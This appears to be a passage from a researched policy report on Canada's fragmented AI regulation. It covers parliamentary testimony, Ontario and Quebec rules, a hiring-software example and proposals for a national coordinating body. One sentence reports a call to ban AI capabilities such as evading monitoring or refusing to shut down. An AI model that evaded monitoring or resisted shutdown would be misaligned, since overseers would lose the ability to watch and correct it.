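In March 2026 Scassa told INDU that the government was exploring how standards and certification could help Canadian businesses meet the EU requirements. In AI for All, the government then promised to renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI program, partly to give companies access to global markets. This partial substitute does not need an act of Parliament, but it works only if European authorities or customers accept the Canadian certificates. It also does little for people in Canada, since a company that sells only in Canada can skip certification.

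Geist doubted that Canada should follow Europe at all. He told INDU that Bill C-27 had largely mirrored an EU approach that "failed to find broad support", and that even France had slowly backed away from it. Bennett disagreed at the same hearing, saying the EU law's categories and framework were "about right" despite flaws in how the law was being carried out. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, sided with Bennett.

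A new digital trade agreement between Canada and the EU could affect the question, but in November Geist (2026) wrote that officials were still doing a legal review of the text and would probably not release it for months.

### The investment objection

Karim Bardeesy, a Liberal MP, asked Scassa about multinational technology companies' claim that regulation scares off investment. She replied that regulation can help innovators by showing them "where and how to act". She also said that "there are some innovations we really need to get in the way of", and that some were already causing harm.

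Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, a Montreal organisation that co-invests in companies' AI projects, gave her some support from industry. He had signed a petition for regulation two years earlier, and said companies need a trusted environment because no director wants a scandal over an AI system. But he thought most industrial AI, such as software for planning maintenance, raised hardly any regulatory issues. Scassa was more worried about industrial systems.

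Barry Sookman, a lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, took the opposite view in his 1 June appearance before INDU, which he announced in *AI Regulation in Canada* (Sookman, 2026). He mainly argued that regulation must not unduly slow innovation. He warned that the wrong rules would not make AI in Canada safer and "would simply mean less Canadian participation in AI" (Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2026). He also rejected the claim, sometimes made by advocates of regulation, that inadequate regulation, low trust and low uptake generally go together.

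Figures in AI for All give Sookman some support. Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI but 15th in the world on individual use, so many people evidently use AI without much trust in it. Businesses have been slower to adopt it, with only 12% using AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The government blames low trust and low literacy for holding adoption back. But Canada also ranks 44th of 47 on AI training and literacy, and these rankings cannot show how much of the slow adoption is due to distrust rather than lack of skill.

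The economic case for oversight is weaker if trust matters less for adoption than the government believes, but Scassa's point about harmful innovations does not depend on adoption rates. She and Billot gave the committee arguments about investment but no figures, so their exchange with MPs does not settle how much money stricter rules might cost Canada.

### Other plans for federal law

Sookman was open to some new rules. He suggested that Canada borrow from the many AI laws of American states, because AI companies already have to comply with them in their main market. This would add little to a multinational's costs, but a small Canadian company with no American customers would face the rules for the first time. Canada would also be adopting priorities that state legislatures had set for their own residents.

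Geist proposed an AI Transparency Act with three requirements:

- AI companies would have to make their corporate policies public.
- They would have to disclose which works their language models include, so that creators could seek to have theirs removed.
- They would have to report on government and police efforts to target users or remove content.

His example was the concern over OpenAI and the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. He said a minister should not have to meet with a company's executives to learn its policies on banning accounts or reporting users to the police.

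This act would make some disclosure compulsory, addressing part of Scassa's complaint about voluntary measures. It would also cover different issues from the government's transparency consultation. But a company could publish a poor policy and still comply, and the retailer's customer would gain nothing unless the published policies covered decisions like hers. Privacy reform, which Geist wanted first, would have to address much of what the act leaves out. Citing Scassa's testimony, he also asked the government to show more clearly what it had already done and how the parts of its strategy fitted together.

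Bennett described existing law much as Scassa did, as complex, incomplete and often hidden from view, but he concluded that Canada needed "an overarching statutory framework for AI", whether or not it was called AIDA. His framework would match duties to risk. It would ban the most manipulative systems, require risk assessments for high-risk ones, especially those that profile people, and give individuals effective redress when automated decisions made without proper human oversight denied their rights. He also wanted credible oversight, and wide consultation before the law was written.

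Of these proposals, Bennett's would help the retailer's customer most, because it would apply before the decision and give her a remedy afterwards. It would also be the hardest to pass, since it would reopen the arguments over AIDA's definitions, enforcement and costs to business. Scassa did not ask INDU for a new general law. Her approach of strengthening existing regulators and making particular rules compulsory could start sooner, but it would leave more gaps if the government never published the map.

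Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who directs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, wanted the government to go much further. An hour before Scassa spoke, he asked INDU for an immediate moratorium on the latest AI agents and a ban on dangerous capabilities, such as evading monitoring or refusing to shut down. When an MP asked Scassa about such agents, she said that "not all agentic AI is going to be bad" and did not endorse a moratorium.

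## Provincial rules and the case for a national coordinating body

Even if Parliament passed every federal reform now under discussion, the provinces would still write many of the rules for AI. The Global Legal Post's *Canada* explains that sections 91 to 95 of the Constitution Act, 1867 divide the power to make laws, and that both levels of government can pass laws that affect AI. Parliament has authority over criminal law, banking, and trade between provinces or with other countries, while the provinces have authority over most employment, most health care, local business and their own public bodies.

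### The limits of federal power

Scassa argued in her 2023 article that this division helped shape AIDA. Earlier federal laws on new technology had faced constitutional challenges. In December 2003 Quebec announced that it would ask its Court of Appeal whether PIPEDA was constitutional, though it later dropped the case. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada split over Parliament's power to pass the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act. AIDA's drafters tried to keep the law within federal powers by limiting companies' duties to interprovincial and international trade.

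Companies within that limit could still have faced two sets of rules. Scassa gave the example of a Quebec company selling a high-impact system in other provinces, which would have had to anonymize data under both AIDA and Quebec's privacy law. She also pointed out that Parliament cannot regulate provincial governments or the systems they build for themselves. She concluded that each province and territory would need its own rules for AI in public bodies and for AI business conducted only within its borders. AIDA's failure left the provinces with even more to do.

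### Ontario's unfinished law for public bodies

Ontario passed the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA) through Bill 194, which received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024. The act can apply to ministries, cities, schools, hospitals, universities and children's aid societies. According to Law360's *Privacy Commissioner*, the act lets the government require these bodies, by regulation, to tell the public how they use AI, manage the risks and set up an accountability framework. Regulations can also restrict them to approved uses of AI.

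Until the government writes those regulations, the AI provisions require almost nothing. In *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*, a blog post from early 2026, Scassa wrote that there had been "no obvious movement" on drafting them. The regulations will also determine which bodies have duties, and could leave out hospitals and universities. In April 2026 Christopher Parsons, a director at the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner, called the law "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). Scassa had criticised AIDA for the same reliance on later regulations.

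Ontario did ask for comments on Bill 194, from 13 May to 11 June 2024. Scassa, the privacy commissioner and the Law Commission of Ontario all replied. Open North's *Reflecting on the Missed Opportunity of Ontario's Bill 194* reports that nearly all the responses called for major changes, but that the bill passed largely unchanged. Open North, a non-profit that works on public technology, had made its own submission, so it was not a neutral observer. Still, the episode complicates Scassa's diagnosis of AIDA, because it suggests that early consultation achieves little if the government does not use the responses.

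Two other documents partly fill the gap. Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive is already in force and requires ministries and provincial agencies to manage risks, document their AI systems and be open about using them. It does not apply to the wider group of public bodies that EDSTA could cover. For that group, the privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published joint principles on 21 January 2026.

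Scassa welcomed the principles as a guide to what the two bodies expect. Under the principles, institutions should have objective evidence that a system does what they bought it for, be ready to explain how it works, and have a way to handle complaints. They should also avoid using a system uniformly on diverse groups, which can lead to discrimination. The principles are recommendations, as Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* notes, but the two bodies say they will use them to assess how institutions adopt AI. The privacy commissioner's office has already investigated exam-monitoring software, AI tools that write up medical appointments, and campus vending machines with face detection.

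### Rights in Quebec and a proposal in Alberta

Quebec's Law 25, passed in September 2021, updated the province's privacy laws for business and for public bodies together. Scassa contrasted this with the federal government, where different ministers have handled the two subjects on different timetables.

Law 25 also gave people rights over automated decisions. Under section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy act, in force since September 2023, a business that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means must tell that person so no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the business must disclose the personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can also have incorrect information corrected and present their case to an employee who can review the decision.

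These rights apply only when a decision is entirely automated. If software ranks the applicants for a job but a recruiter makes the final choice, the rights do not apply, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking.

In August 2025 Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner published recommendations for a standalone provincial AI law, which Commissioner Diane McLeod said would help build trust in AI. Carters' *AI Governance in Alberta* reports her view that the province's three privacy statutes provide only limited oversight of AI, and that even strong privacy laws could not address all its risks. An Alberta statute could cover the local businesses that AIDA would have missed, but it could also add another set of rules for companies that operate across the country.

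The proposal is only advice to the provincial government. MLT Aikins' 2026 survey, *AI governance*, still described a patchwork of provincial initiatives, privacy laws and soft law.

### One hiring tool in two provinces

Suppose a furniture retailer with 300 employees is hiring for one store in Ottawa and another across the river in Gatineau, Quebec. It uses the same software for both stores to score résumés and automatically reject those below a cutoff. A woman applies to both stores, and the software rejects both applications.

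| | Ottawa, Ontario | Gatineau, Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| When the retailer must tell her about the software | In the job posting | By the time it rejects her |
| What she can demand | No right to her data or to reasons | The data used, the main reasons and factors, and corrections |
| Human review | No right to one | A chance to present her case to an employee who can review the decision |
| Where to complain about missing notice | Ontario's labour ministry | Commission d'accès à l'information, the privacy regulator |
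| Where to complain about discrimination | Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario | Quebec's human rights commission |

Ontario's notice rule comes from the Working for Workers Four Act, or Bill 149, and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Balita's *Ontario's New Employment Law* (2025). It requires employers to say in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. They do not have to explain how the software works. Employers with fewer than 25 employees are exempt.

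While the bill was before the legislature, the Ontario Human Rights Commission called the rule a positive first step. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario said it was not enough to address the risks. Scassa's submission drew attention to existing biases in AI and recommended amendments, according to the University of Ottawa's *Teresa Scassa contributes to Ontario legislative consultation on labour law reform*.

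The Ottawa applicant has no right to her data because of a gap between federal and provincial law. Ontario has no general privacy law for businesses, and the federal law, PIPEDA, covers job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. PIPEDA would protect her data if she were buying a sofa from the retailer.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Two Toronto workers' groups told the legislature that Ontario's complaint-based enforcement of employment law does not work, partly because employees fear reprisals, according to Law Times' *Latest employment law reform includes new disclosure rules for AI*. And if the retailer leaves out the notice, an applicant may never learn that she had grounds to complain.

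Human rights law prohibits discrimination in hiring in both provinces, but she would need evidence. In Quebec the retailer's reasons might show that the software penalised her for a gap in employment during maternity leave. In Ontario she would probably have to start legal proceedings to find that out. AIDA would have required the retailer to test the software for bias before using it, but neither province does. Quebec does require a privacy impact assessment when a business buys or builds a system that handles personal information.

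### Rules that are hard to find

The retailer's lawyers would have to check Ontario's employment law, Quebec's privacy act, two human rights statutes and any guidance from regulators. Scassa said in her INDU testimony (House of Commons, 2026) that much of Canada's AI regulation is "difficult to detect unless you follow it closely". She argued that this undermines public trust and particularly burdens small and medium-sized businesses.

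These rules burden small firms. Stevenson and da Mota report in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that more than 98% of Canada's technology firms are small or very small, and 85% have fewer than ten employees. Ontario exempts firms this small from the notice duty when they hire, but the exemption does not help a five-person company that sells hiring software to larger employers. Its customers will expect the product to meet the rules in every province where they operate.

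The new federal strategy does not simplify this. In July 2026, *Canada's AI strategy*, an article in National Magazine, quoted Scassa calling AI law "complex, multi-faceted, and changing and evolving all the time". Brent Arnold, a lawyer who chairs the Canadian Internet Society, told the magazine that businesses would have to deal with conflicting laws.

Scassa's point about trust is harder to confirm. Rules can hardly reassure people who have never heard of them, but learning about the rules will not always reassure people either. The applicant in Ottawa, for example, would find that she had very few rights if she looked them up.

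### What a coordinating body could do

Scassa proposed a national coordinating body. She told INDU that it could make the rules more coherent and easier to see, and promote harmonisation between the federal government and the provinces. It could also serve as an ombuds office, which takes complaints from the public and tries to resolve them. "There must be ways for Canadians to surface their concerns about AI systems", she said, and she wanted these to cover both the public and the private sector. She did not tell the committee who would set up the body, who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

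A national coordinating body would need different powers for each task. Publishing a guide to the rules in every province would take only staff and money, and would help the retailer and the applicant right away. Making federal rules more coherent would require regulators to work together, which some already do. The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum brings together the Competition Bureau, the federal privacy commissioner, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator and the Copyright Board, and in September 2025 it published a paper on synthetic media. But its members are all federal, and none handles employment or human rights complaints.

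Sookman (2026) also wanted a single department to coordinate AI regulation. The most experienced regulator in each field would have authority over AI there, such as Health Canada for health. This works well where one regulator clearly leads, but hiring software concerns labour, privacy and human rights authorities at once. Most of these are provincial, so a federal department could not coordinate them without the provinces' consent.

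The ombuds role would be the hardest to set up. Parliament probably could not let a federal office demand hiring records from a local store or an Ontario hospital. The office could send complaints to the right regulator, which would help people who do not know where to begin. It would need matching provincial laws to investigate those complaints itself. Even then, it might achieve little without the power to make orders, which the federal Privacy Commissioner also lacks under PIPEDA.

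### Whether the provinces would join

A body that already includes every government might be easier for the provinces to accept than a new federal one. In *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, Naglie (2026), a former adviser in Ontario's finance ministry, proposed using the Committee on Internal Trade, where the federal, provincial and territorial governments work to remove trade barriers within Canada. The provinces would keep their own laws, but governments would agree on common forms for risk assessments and incident reports so that a supplier could do the paperwork once and use it everywhere.

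Naglie warned that such committees tend to "drift into process" unless politicians back them. The proposal therefore gives the committee a public work plan with deadlines, and would let the federal government make some funding conditional on provinces aligning their rules. Conditional funding might persuade some provinces but antagonise others. A trade committee might also treat protections for applicants mainly as costs to business, much as Brandusescu and Sieber feared that ISED would favour industry.

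Ontario could join easily, because it has not yet written its EDSTA regulations and could base them on a shared model. Quebec already gives people stronger rights, and would have reason to refuse any common standard that weakened them.

The joint investigation of OpenAI shows that governments can cooperate on AI without a new body. But every commissioner who took part enforces a privacy law covering private companies, and Ontario's commissioner has no such law to enforce.

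### Coordination in place of new rules

Stevenson and da Mota go further than Scassa and argue that Canada should put coordination ahead of new rules. Their article, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Waterloo think tank, is about coordination between countries rather than provinces. They reason that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow Canadian rules, so a comprehensive AI law would mainly add costs for Canadian firms. They want countries to accept one another's assessments of AI systems, share document templates and let companies test a product against several countries' rules at once.

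In support, they cite a study of nearly 3,000 start-ups founded by Canadians, which found that only a third of the high-potential ones launched in 2024 still had their headquarters in Canada. This is weak evidence against a Canadian AI law, because Canada had none when those companies left or stayed.

Stevenson and da Mota's plan would help a Canadian company sell its hiring software in Europe. People in Canada could also benefit if the company made the same safer product for both markets, but nothing would require it to. Stevenson and da Mota accept that Canada needs its own rules in some areas, including online harms, Indigenous data rights, and federally regulated industries such as banking, but they do not list hiring by provincially regulated employers.

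Harmonisation within Canada has a similar limit. Common forms would help the retailer meet the duties that both provinces impose, but Ontario would have to pass a law to give the Ottawa applicant a right to reasons. Scassa treated oversight and compulsory rules as a separate matter and did not offer the coordinating body as a substitute for them.
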